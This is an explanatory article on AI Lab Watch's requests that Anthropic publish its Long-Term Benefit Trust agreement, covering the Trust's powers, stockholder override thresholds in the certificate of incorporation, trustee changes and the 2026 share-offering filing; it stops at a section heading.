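# AI Lab Watch's demands that Anthropic publish its Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement

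## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and what did Anthropic say about it in 2023?

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that listed steps AI companies could take to make their technology safer and graded the leading companies on them. In May 2024 he called on one of those companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to publish the agreement behind its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), an independent group of trustees with the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. The dispute is about how much control this really gives the trustees, because Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but had not said how large.

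Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, and in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with anyone. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he mainly asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, the contract that creates the Trust and sets out what the trustees may do, who can enforce it and how it can change. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Luis Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the exhibits.

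When Stein-Perlman wrote, outsiders knew the Trust's design mainly from two texts of autumn 2023. Anthropic published a post in September. In October, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, described the arrangement in more legal detail. Morley is a professor at Yale Law School, and Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All three had helped design and draft the Trust, so they knew the contract directly but also wrote as advocates for their client's structure.

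### Why Anthropic wanted a different kind of stockholder

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. Stockholders can also remove directors or sue them for failing in their duties, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic argued in its post that this pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. The company saw less of a problem where the people a business affects can bargain with it, as customers, workers and suppliers can. The general public has no contract to negotiate but is still affected by externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory.

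Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale. It listed national security risks, economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity", along with enormous benefits to health and safety. It thought laws and social norms had not yet caught up.

Anthropic was already a Delaware public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board that held back a new model because of its dangers could cite that purpose in its defence.

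But the legal form gives the public no power over the board. Stockholders still elect the directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them. Anthropic concluded that its directors were allowed to weigh the public interest but had too little incentive to do so. It intended the Trust to provide that incentive by acting as what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for its Series A, an early funding round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the structure while it searched for suitable trustees.

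### How the Trust gets its power

When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. This stock lets the Trust elect and remove certain directors. It gives the Trust almost no claim on the company's money because, as Morley and colleagues explained, the shares are few and their economic rights are limited. The trustees receive modest pay and no equity, so they do not gain financially when Anthropic's value rises.

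According to Morley and colleagues, the Class T stock would let the trustees fill one of Anthropic's five board seats at first, then two, then three. Each step depended on time or on how much money Anthropic had raised. Anthropic did not publish the fundraising amounts but promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years in any case, which meant by 2027.

Four directors sat on the board in autumn 2023: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker who represented the Series A investors; and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist who had led the Series C round. The Trust was to fill the vacant fifth seat first and later gain the right to fill the seats held by Daniela Amodei and Muehlhauser. Investors kept representation on the board through a new seat, which Series C and later investors elect. The Trust's power to elect a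 majority of the board is still central to the design in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share offering.

Anthropic said it was going slowly partly to give itself time to correct an untested structure. It also suspected that a young company often works best when few parties have a say in its governance, and that checks and balances matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

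The trustees influence Anthropic's conduct indirectly, by choosing most of the board that oversees its management. They do not run the company or approve its products themselves. Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events and did not expect the trustees to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit seldom conflict. For example, it said the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attack by foreign states, when they are tempted to be first to market.

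Class T stock also comes with what Anthropic called "protective provisions", which require the company to notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. Morley and colleagues specified that the notice comes in advance. Neither they nor Anthropic mentioned a right to block these actions, so a trustee who objected would have to work through the directors.

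### The trustees and their duties

In a typical private trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes such a trust valid without an identifiable beneficiary as long as its purpose is possible to attain.

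The Trust's purpose matches the company's. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must ensure the company "combines its pursuit of profit" with its mission. Under that wording, the trustees have no mandate to put safety above everything else, and a trustee who ignored the company's finances would be neglecting part of the job.

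Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, who led the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation
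- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports projects in the effective altruism movement

Trustees serve one-year terms, and after the first group, trustees elect their successors. Morley and colleagues compared this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose their successors, and said the terms are short so that trustees face frequent review by their peers. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional "Administrative Trustee", with narrow powers intended to keep the Trust under Delaware's courts and law.

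The lawyers also described a separate agreement about information, which Anthropic's post had left out. It lets the trustees ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer data or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit to the Trust. The agreement is important because the trustees' main power is to hire and fire directors, and they need some way to learn how the directors are doing.

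### Changing the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it up as an example to other companies. That made the amendment rules hard to write, because they had to allow mistakes in the first draft to be fixed without making it easy for stockholders to undo the Trust when it got in their way.

The company expected the trustees and either the board or the stockholders to agree to most changes. But it also included "failsafe" provisions, which allow changes to the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree". A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as 75% or 85%.

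According to a more exact account by Morley and colleagues, the same three procedures apply to any amendment that could materially alter the Trust or its rights, whether it changes Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the Trust Agreement or the Trust's main contracts with Anthropic.

| Who must agree | Trustees' consent | When the route is open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trustees and the stockholders | Needed | No end date given |
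| The trustees and Anthropic's directors | Needed | Until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board |
| A supermajority of stockholders | Not needed | No end date given; the required share rises over time |

The lawyers did not explain why the directors' route to changing the Trust ends. Presumably it is because the trustees would by then choose most of the directors, and the two groups could rewrite the Trust together without stockholders.

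The supermajority route is the stockholder override, and Anthropic and its lawyers justified it somewhat differently. Anthropic cited the Trust's "experimental nature" and argued that such a structure is rarely right on the first try, so someone must be able to repair it. The lawyers described the override as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects stockholders' interests. ("Voting Trustees" is their term for the five people on the Trust.) The lawyers' reason is broader because it also covers the case where the Trust works as designed but the stockholders dislike what the trustees have done.

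Anthropic and the lawyers both described the supermajority required for an override as increasing over time. Anthropic tied the increases to the growth of the Trust's power, reasoning that as the stakes rose, the company would have more experience and less need to revise the design. The lawyers likewise wrote that the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. This made the override easiest to use while the trustees could elect only one or two directors, and hardest once they could elect a majority.

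### Enforcing the Trust

A trust without beneficiaries has nobody with an obvious right to complain if the trustees ignore its purpose, so Delaware's statute lets the terms of the trust appoint someone to enforce it. Anthropic's post did not say who could enforce its trust, but Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust Agreement authorises enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned a sufficient percentage of the company's equity for a sufficient time.

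The lawyers presented this clause as one of the ways the trustees are held accountable, along with their one-year terms and duty to consult. Read that way, it lets the company or its long-standing investors go to court to hold the trustees to the terms of the Trust, which include regard for stockholders' financial interests. This power is separate from the override, which lets stockholders rewrite the agreement. The lawyers named no one outside the company and its stockholders who could enforce the Trust.

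### What both texts left out

On the override and on enforcement, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers disclosed the following in 2023:

- the percentage of votes that a supermajority required at any stage, and the size of the later increases
- whose votes counted towards it, meaning which classes of stock took part and whether they voted together or separately
- the share of Anthropic's equity that a group of stockholders needed in order to enforce the Trust, and how long they must have held it
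- the text of the Trust Agreement itself

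## What did Stein-Perlman ask Anthropic to publish, and why?

In his post of 27 May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. He worked from the three public sources he knew of: Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the account by Morley and colleagues, and a 2023 Vox article by Dylan Matthews.

### The requests

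In the AI Lab Watch post, he asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, along with any other relevant documents, and to say whether and when the trustees had elected directors. He called three steps especially vital:

- publishing how the Trust or its powers can change
- committing to announce any changes publicly
- clarifying what was happening with the Trust at the time

The last item responded to a Vox report that the Trust would elect a fifth director in autumn 2023. Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic had not said whether this happened, or who now sat on the board or the Trust. The commitment to announce changes matters because stockholders could otherwise amend the agreement after it was published, while outsiders went on relying on the old version.

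Stein-Perlman would have settled for less than the full text. Anthropic could have published only the percentages required for an override, or perhaps let an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it. Using an auditor would have kept the wording private, but readers would have had to rely on the auditor to notice which clauses mattered. He preferred the full text because, unlike some other company policies, the agreement is a legal document that determines what the parties can do to each other.

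"I just object to the secrecy," Stein-Perlman wrote. He did not ask Anthropic to make the Trust stronger. He wrote that perhaps some other group should have power over it, to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, or just to appease investors.

### Whether an override makes the Trust powerless

Stein-Perlman's argument starts from the stockholder override, under which the trustees keep their powers only while enough stockholders accept them. He pointed out that the override could constrain the trustees even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who expect to lose their powers over an unpopular decision may avoid making it. An outsider who saw no override for years could not tell whether the stockholders approved of the trustees' decisions or the trustees had avoided unpopular ones.

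Stein-Perlman left open whether the Trust was powerless. He wrote that public information was "consistent with" the Trust being quite subordinate to stockholders, but that it might also provide strong independent accountability. For that, the board and stockholders would need to have much less power over the Trust than they might have, or use their power with great restraint, and the trustees would need to know this.

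Readers debated the claim under a copy of the AI Lab Watch post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter called Cullen thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because legal and political limits on a power do not abolish it. Congress can override a US president's veto or impeach the president, yet nobody concludes that presidents are powerless. Cullen would call the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. According to the 2023 descriptions, an override takes a supermajority and the required share rises, which supports Cullen on this narrow point.

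Another commenter, Larks, replied that a president's veto really is useless if the opposing party holds a supermajority in the legislature and votes together. Larks also cited OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to TIME, OpenAI reinstated Altman five days later under pressure from its main investor, Microsoft, venture capitalists, and its own staff. Larks thought this made the board "effectively powerless" to remove Altman, whatever its legal rights.

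Cullen answered that the dismissal could have succeeded in slightly different circumstances. For much of that period, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 50%. Larks objected that the odds might have been low only because the traders knew little, for instance about OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

Cullen and Larks disagreed partly about the definition of a word. Under either definition, the trustees' position depends on how many votes are needed to override them and whether one group controls that many. An 85% threshold gives them little protection if stockholders with 90% of the votes act together, but even a 60% threshold could protect them well if the votes are spread among stockholders who disagree. Anthropic had published neither the threshold nor the distribution of votes. Cullen agreed that more information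 about the Trust would be very valuable, so the objection was more to Stein-Perlman's headline than to his request.

### Who could reach a supermajority

Stein-Perlman suggested that a few investors, "perhaps Amazon and Google", might control a large fraction of Anthropic's shares and easily reach a supermajority. The two companies had together invested about $6 billion.

This was the weakest part of his case. In the same week, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that neither company owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards the supermajority. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, so even if their shares had carried votes, the two together would have fallen far short of a supermajority.

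However, excluding non-voting shares gives the other stockholders a larger share of the vote. If 40% of a company's shares have no vote, someone who owns 10% of all the shares casts about 17% of the votes. Israel said that the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, had no votes either. His answer ruled out the two most obvious candidates but did not identify the stockholders who could carry out an override, and Stein-Perlman then asked who they were.

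Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter on the forum, wanted an override to require agreement from many independent people. One of Dukakis's ideas was to give each stockholder votes equal to the square root of their shares. An investor with 10,000 shares would then get 100 votes, while a hundred employees with 100 shares each would together get 1,000. Dukakis noted that the investor could also get 1,000 votes by splitting the stake among a hundred shell companies. A rule that shares lose their votes when they change hands might prevent this, but Dukakis worried that it could cause problems if Anthropic went public.

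Stein-Perlman also quoted the lawyers' sentence about enforcement by long-standing stockholders and said, "I don't know what this means." Dukakis guessed that the holding period was meant to deter corporate raiders. A raider might decide that safety commitments were holding down Anthropic's profits, buy enough shares to replace the management, and sell once the price had risen. But Morley and colleagues mentioned a holding period only for enforcing the Trust. Neither they nor Anthropic mentioned one for the override, which is the power a raider would use.

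Campbell Hutcheson gave a more convincing explanation in January 2025: the clause probably just gives the company and its stockholders the role that beneficiaries play in an ordinary trust. That would make the clause fairly ordinary, though Hutcheson did not know whether it also allowed them to dissolve the Trust.

### What the silence implied

Stein-Perlman's most contestable step was treating Anthropic's silence as evidence. He wrote that he "basically fail[ed] to imagine" how publication would hurt Anthropic much unless the terms were weak and would make it look bad. He thought publishing a few percentages would do especially little harm, and he inferred that the company benefited from the ambiguity.

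Zachary Brown suggested the opposite explanation in the comments on the AI Lab Watch post. He said the terms might be strong, and Anthropic might fear that publishing them would make it look vulnerable to turmoil like OpenAI's. On this view, Anthropic was protecting its reputation with investors, staff and other stakeholders, who want its decisions to be predictable.

Some evidence supports Brown's explanation. During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients repeatedly asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. He told TIME that directors elected by the Trust also owe duties to stockholders, which would make it hard for them to act as drastically as OpenAI's board had.

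Stein-Perlman acknowledged that Brown might be right, but noted that people at Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence. He quoted Dario Amodei saying that some traditional investors were alarmed that "this body of random people" could act against shareholder value. Brown also expected Anthropic's major investors to know the details already. If so, secrecy could reassure only people outside that group, such as customers, employees and future investors.

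Another possibility is that Anthropic was silent out of habit. The commenter Habryka had often asked its employees to clarify the company's commitments, but they said they could not give answers that might be taken as official, so Habryka had to rely on the company's publications. Such a policy explains why individual employees would not answer Stein-Perlman's questions, but not why the company itself published so little. Stein-Perlman did get one informal reply, from Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who said he expected the company to publish more about its governance in future.

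Anthropic's silence is stronger evidence of weak terms if a company with strong terms would be unlikely to stay silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially puts the chance of weak terms at 30% and thinks a company with weak terms would hide them 90% of the time. If a company with strong terms would hide them only 10% of the time, silence raises the chance of weak terms to about 79%. If a company with strong terms would hide them 60% of the time, for reasons like Brown's, the chance rises only to about 39%.

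Stein-Perlman's inference depends on the 10% figure being roughly right. He based that figure on being unable to think of another serious downside to publishing, but Brown then named a plausible one. Anthropic's silence was therefore only slight evidence of weak terms.

Ozzie Gooen argued for disclosure on the grounds that few boards and similar bodies are very effective, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which ones are. Gooen concluded that people should expect a new one to be mediocre, especially in extreme cases, until they see a good deal of evidence otherwise. Gooen did not think companies deserve the benefit of the doubt just because such evidence is hard to provide. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, and it is a better reason to ask for the agreement than the inference from silence because it would apply equally to a company with excellent terms.

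The text of the agreement alone could prove little. When Dukakis asked whether governance bodies tend to fail by design or in practice, Gooen said in practice. Stein-Perlman similarly wrote, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the AI Lab Watch post, that the Trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives and might fail even if nobody who drafted the agreement meant to weaken it. His post raised a narrower worry, that anyone who read the agreement would see at once that the Trust had no real power. Publication could settle that question, but not whether the trustees would use the powers they had.

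### What readers can check in a published trust agreement

The Oversight Board (2019), which reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, publishes the agreement for the trust that funds and oversees it. Like Anthropic's Trust, it is a Delaware purpose trust that a technology company set up to protect independent judgement. Meta has less at stake, because the trustees do not elect its directors. But the agreement covers several questions that Anthropic had left unanswered when Stein-Perlman wrote.

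| Question | Oversight Board trust | Anthropic's Trust, as described in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can amend the agreement? | The trustees, with Meta's consent | The trustees with the directors or stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders alone |
| What is a supermajority? | More than 66%, for a vote of the trustees | No figure given |
| Who chooses new trustees? | Meta | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
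| When did the agreement change? | The text lists the dates | No dates given |

Under the amendment clause, Meta can block changes but cannot make them alone. It also cannot revoke the trust. In this respect, the Oversight Board's trustees are better protected than Anthropic's, whose stockholders can act without them.

Other clauses give Meta a good deal of control. The trustees need Meta's consent to adopt an investment plan, change the jurisdiction that governs the trust or move its assets to another trust. They can recommend more funding, but Meta decides whether to provide it "in its sole and absolute discretion".

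Meta also appoints the trustees, first for two years and then for terms of three years, and during certain periods it can direct any of them to resign without giving a reason. Over several years, it could replace trustees who refused an amendment it wanted. A reader who saw only the amendment clause would miss this, which is a good argument for publishing a whole agreement and not just selected terms.

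Meta's example also slightly weakens the inference from silence. Its terms are public even though they are not especially flattering to the company, so companies with weak terms do not always hide them.

The agreement also gives the dates of past amendments: three in 2020, one in 2023, a full restatement in June 2025 and a further amendment that December. One clause lets Meta direct a trustee to resign during the first "sixtwelve (612) months" of a renewed term, apparently because someone changed six months to twelve without deleting the old figure. Meta can also direct a resignation in the last six months of a term. If twelve is the correct number, Meta can now force a trustee out during half of each three-year renewed term, up from a third.

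## What did the certificate of incorporation and later announcements reveal?

On 11 June 2024, two weeks after calling for Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, Stein-Perlman obtained the current and earlier versions of the company's certificate of incorporation. Every Delaware corporation files its certificate with the state, and anyone can order a copy. He described Anthropic's the next day in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The documents included percentages that Anthropic had left out of its own account of the Trust, but he thought that all his concerns "still stand in some form".

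He also shared the certificates in an online folder, which the software developer Simon Willison used to trace how Anthropic's legal purpose had changed. According to Willison (2026), the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and every later version up to 2024 refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Outsiders can follow such changes because the company files each new certificate with the state.

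### The voting thresholds

The certificate sets a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for certain changes to the Trust's rights. Stockholders can reach it through a class-by-class vote or a combined vote. In a class-by-class vote, the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock and the holders of other voting preferred stock must each approve the change. (Preferred stock is the kind investors usually buy in a funding round.) A combined vote counts all voting stockholders together, including employees who own voting stock.

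| Approval needed | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class-by-class vote: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Class-by-class vote: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Class-by-class vote: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Combined vote: all counted votes | At least 75% | At least 85% |

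These figures all exclude preferred stock without voting rights. They also exclude the votes attached to Class T stock, so the Trust cannot use its own shares to block a change.

The Trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors on the "Final Phase-In Date", and the thresholds rose one year later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the definition of that date as the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic reached the funding target early, so the Trust's right to elect a majority began in November 2024 and the higher thresholds applied from November 2025.

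Stein-Perlman thought that if Anthropic's 2023 description of the override referred to these rules, it was "odd and misleading". He did not explain why, but the description clearly differs from the rules. Anthropic had said the override required large supermajorities, but until November 2025 bare majorities of three groups were enough. It had also said the required share would rise as the Trust's power phased in, but the increase came a year after the phase-in ended, so for that year the trustees could elect most of the board while the lower thresholds still applied.

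### What the thresholds apply to

According to AI Lab Watch, the 85% threshold applies to amending the certificate's section on Class T stock and the article that contains the amendment rules, not to overriding the Trust. The certificate also covers converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock, which would end the Trust's special voting rights.

The Trust Agreement is a separate contract from the certificate, and its requirements for an override could be higher, lower or the same. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's 2023 description might refer to the agreement, which would explain why the description doesn't match the certificate.

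An amendment to the certificate's Class T section also needs the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so any two can block it. The trustees' right to elect a majority gives them little protection against an amendment until they use it. If they have filled three seats, their directors can block an amendment even if one of them sides with management, but if they have filled only one, the other four directors can approve it over that director's objection.

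Stein-Perlman thought the board vote would eventually give the Trust "tons of protection" against amendments to the certificate, though not necessarily against changes to the Trust Agreement. Another clause seemed to go further by preventing Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while the Class T stock existed, which would be until the Trust chose to convert it. He called this reading "crazy" and set it aside, suspecting he had misunderstood.

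He was less satisfied with a clause about takeovers. From July 2024, Anthropic could not sell or transfer stock carrying at least half of all votes without first giving the Trust five days to intervene. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, although he did not know how much that would burden the company. With a high threshold, a buyer could gain a great deal of influence without the trustees being notified.

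He found no major problems in the certificate and considered this slightly good news. But he has no legal training in this area and warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole. He wanted someone with expertise in corporate law to read it too.

### Who could pass or block a change

Under the 85% rule, opponents with just over 15% of the counted votes can block a change in a combined vote. Under the earlier 75% rule, they would have needed just over 25%.

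But the opponents must also defeat the class-by-class vote, in which a change can pass with much less support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders have 20 of the 100 votes, Series A holders have 10, other investors with voting preferred stock have 40, and employees and everyone else have 30. Since November 2025, a change could pass with 50 votes: 15 from the founders, 5 from Series A holders and 30 from the other investors. Before then, 38 votes could have been enough. The change could pass even if the employees and everyone else in their group opposed it, although their 30 votes are nearly twice the number needed to block a combined vote.

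*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's statement that the seven co-founders each own a roughly equal share of the company. If all seven count as founders under the certificate and hold equal voting stock, a class-by-class vote under these rules now needs six of them, because five out of seven is only 71%, so any two could block it.

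Together, the founders might also be able to block a combined vote. A person close to Anthropic told Weinberg and Pau that Amodei owned roughly 2%, which implies about 14% for all seven. If a tenth of the company's shares carried no votes, that 14% would be about 15.6% of the counted votes, just enough to block a vote that requires 85%. These rough figures, from August 2026, suggest that outside investors would struggle to change the certificate if all seven founders objected. The thresholds protect the Trust much less if the founders and investors agree.

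The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Amazon's and Google's dealings with Anthropic in 2024, and its findings support Anthropic's statement that neither investor had votes. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) reports that Google held only non-voting shares, and that the two companies planned for Google's loans to convert into non-voting shares too. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) describes Amazon's $4 billion investment as two notes, a form of loan, that could convert into non-voting equity in certain circumstances.

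The size of their investment therefore does not affect the thresholds. Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%, according to court documents described in Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Even if all that stock had carried votes, Google alone could not have blocked a combined vote under the 85% rule.

Google and Amazon had other ways to influence Anthropic, since they supplied it with computing power and had the right to consult and advise its management on significant business issues. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. It did not decide this question for Amazon, whose investment fell outside its jurisdiction for other reasons. Neither company's commercial leverage gave it a vote on the Trust,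 which was Stein-Perlman's specific concern.

### A narrower set of requests

Stein-Perlman later tried to work out from public information who held Anthropic's voting stock. He concluded that this was not really possible, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes. But he learned enough to write, in a comment on the LessWrong copy, that he tentatively considered the Transfer Approval Threshold "super reasonable".

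Stein-Perlman had also become less worried about enforcement. An independent person told him that the clause allowing the company and long-standing stockholders to enforce the Trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it, and he remained somewhat suspicious.

He now asked Anthropic for two things:

- a commitment to announce certain major changes to the Trust promptly and publicly
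- publication of the Trust Agreement and any other relevant documents, or permission for someone outside Anthropic whom he trusted to read the agreement and publish whether they had serious concerns

The reader could sign a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic would not have to make the wording public. This resembles the audit Stein-Perlman had suggested in May, except that the reader would have to be someone he trusted. That would reassure him more than an auditor chosen by Anthropic alone.

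He added that this was not a high priority for him and he just got "annoyed when Anthropic brags about its LTBT" without having shown that the Trust is great. By then he was asking the company to support its public claims, and no longer suggesting that the Trust was probably weak.

The certificate mentions a Voting Agreement, a separate contract about the election of directors, and appears to allow the Trust to join it. Another commenter asked whether the Trust had done so, and whether the contract let anyone direct how the Class T stock is voted. Stein-Perlman's requests covered this only under "other relevant documents".

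### Appointments and empty seats

Stein-Perlman had also asked in May 2024 whether the trustees had elected any directors. Anthropic announced that month that the trustees had elected Jay Kreps, a technology executive. The election came about eight months later than Anthropic had originally planned. AI Lab Watch still asked why it had taken so long and how the trustees had chosen Kreps.

| Date | Event | Position afterwards |
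| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves the Trust | Four trustees |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves the Trust | Three trustees |
| May 2024 | Anthropic announces Kreps's election | One director elected by the Trust |
| July 2024 | The Trust gains the right to a second seat | Right to elect two of five directors |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains the right to a third seat | Right to elect three of five directors |
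| May 2026 | Kreps resigns from the board | One of the Trust's seats is empty |
| 9 July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins the Trust | Four trustees |
| August 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar leaves the Trust | Three trustees |
| 21 October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins the Trust | Four trustees |

The trustees were slow to fill several seats. In his comment on the LessWrong copy, Stein-Perlman called it "pretty concerning" that they had not replaced Matheny or Christiano, and noted that they had not filled Luke Muehlhauser's former board seat either. Two years later the Trust was again short of members, and only its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original five.

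Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine on the trust. Fontaine leads the Center for a New American Security, a policy research institute. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the following month to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs's appointment still left Cuéllar's seat vacant.

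Cuéllar's move shows a limit to the rule that trustees hold no equity. A trustee may still hope for a senior job at the company, even though the trustees are supposed to choose directors who will supervise its managers. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected any of Cuéllar's decisions. The trustees' pay looks less modest than Anthropic's lawyers had suggested in 2023. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau that it came to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

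*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), sets out how stockholders divided the board's seven seats on 7 October 2026. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust had the right to elect the other four directors. One of those four seats was empty, and the others were held by Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, a drug company executive.

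The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but for at least five months it did not have one. The trustees had not replaced Kreps, so their directors made up only half of the six people serving. The trustees could have secured a majority by filling the seat. Until they did, Dario Amodei could break an even split as chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest.

As loops pointed out, Anthropic did not mention that the Trust had appointed Liddell when it announced that he had joined the board. Loops worked this out only by identifying who had elected the other directors. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of information two years earlier.

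When Bernanke was appointed by the Trust, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as an independent body "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Press reports gave readers little help in judging how strong that check was. Kahn explained the Trust's power over the board but not the stockholders' power to change the Trust. An earlier profile, The Information's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*, mentioned this power but said only that using it required an "unspecified supermajority".

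### What remained hidden on 7 October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic amended its certificate again to prepare for selling shares to the public. Loops read the new version and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into common stock required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock.

This matches the reading of the 2024 certificate that Stein-Perlman had dismissed as crazy. It also helps explain the puzzle about the thresholds. The certificate apparently does not contain the override that Anthropic and its lawyers had described, so loops inferred that the override was in the Trust Agreement. If so, the 75% and 85% figures that Stein-Perlman found may have had nothing to do with it.

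Earlier versions of the certificate contained another limit on the Trust. Certain decisions, listed in a private agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. A Trust majority of three on the old five-member board would have been 60%, just short of that threshold. Loops did not find this rule in the September version, but thought the private Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

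The Voting Agreement was also still private. The certificate uses it to define the company's founders, so loops inferred that it was already in force. Another clause lets the Trust enter the agreement without this counting as a transfer of its stock. Loops thought the Trust was probably a party to the agreement and might have promised to appoint directors in certain ways. Such a promise could weaken the trustees' independence even if no stockholder could override them.

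Loops therefore asked Anthropic to publish both the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement. The Trust had no duty to file its agreement publicly, but Anthropic might have to release the documents as part of its share offering. Loops wanted them immediately, though a delay of a month or two would be "not that bad". Anthropic filed its S-1 nineteen days later.

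## What did the October 2026 stock-market filing disclose, and which demands did it meet?

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company needs before selling shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The exhibits included a trust agreement, 29 months after Stein-Perlman asked for one. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion.

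The filing largely met Stein-Perlman's main request. But Anthropic changed who holds power over the company as part of the offering, so the published terms may differ from the ones he asked about in 2024.

### What Anthropic published

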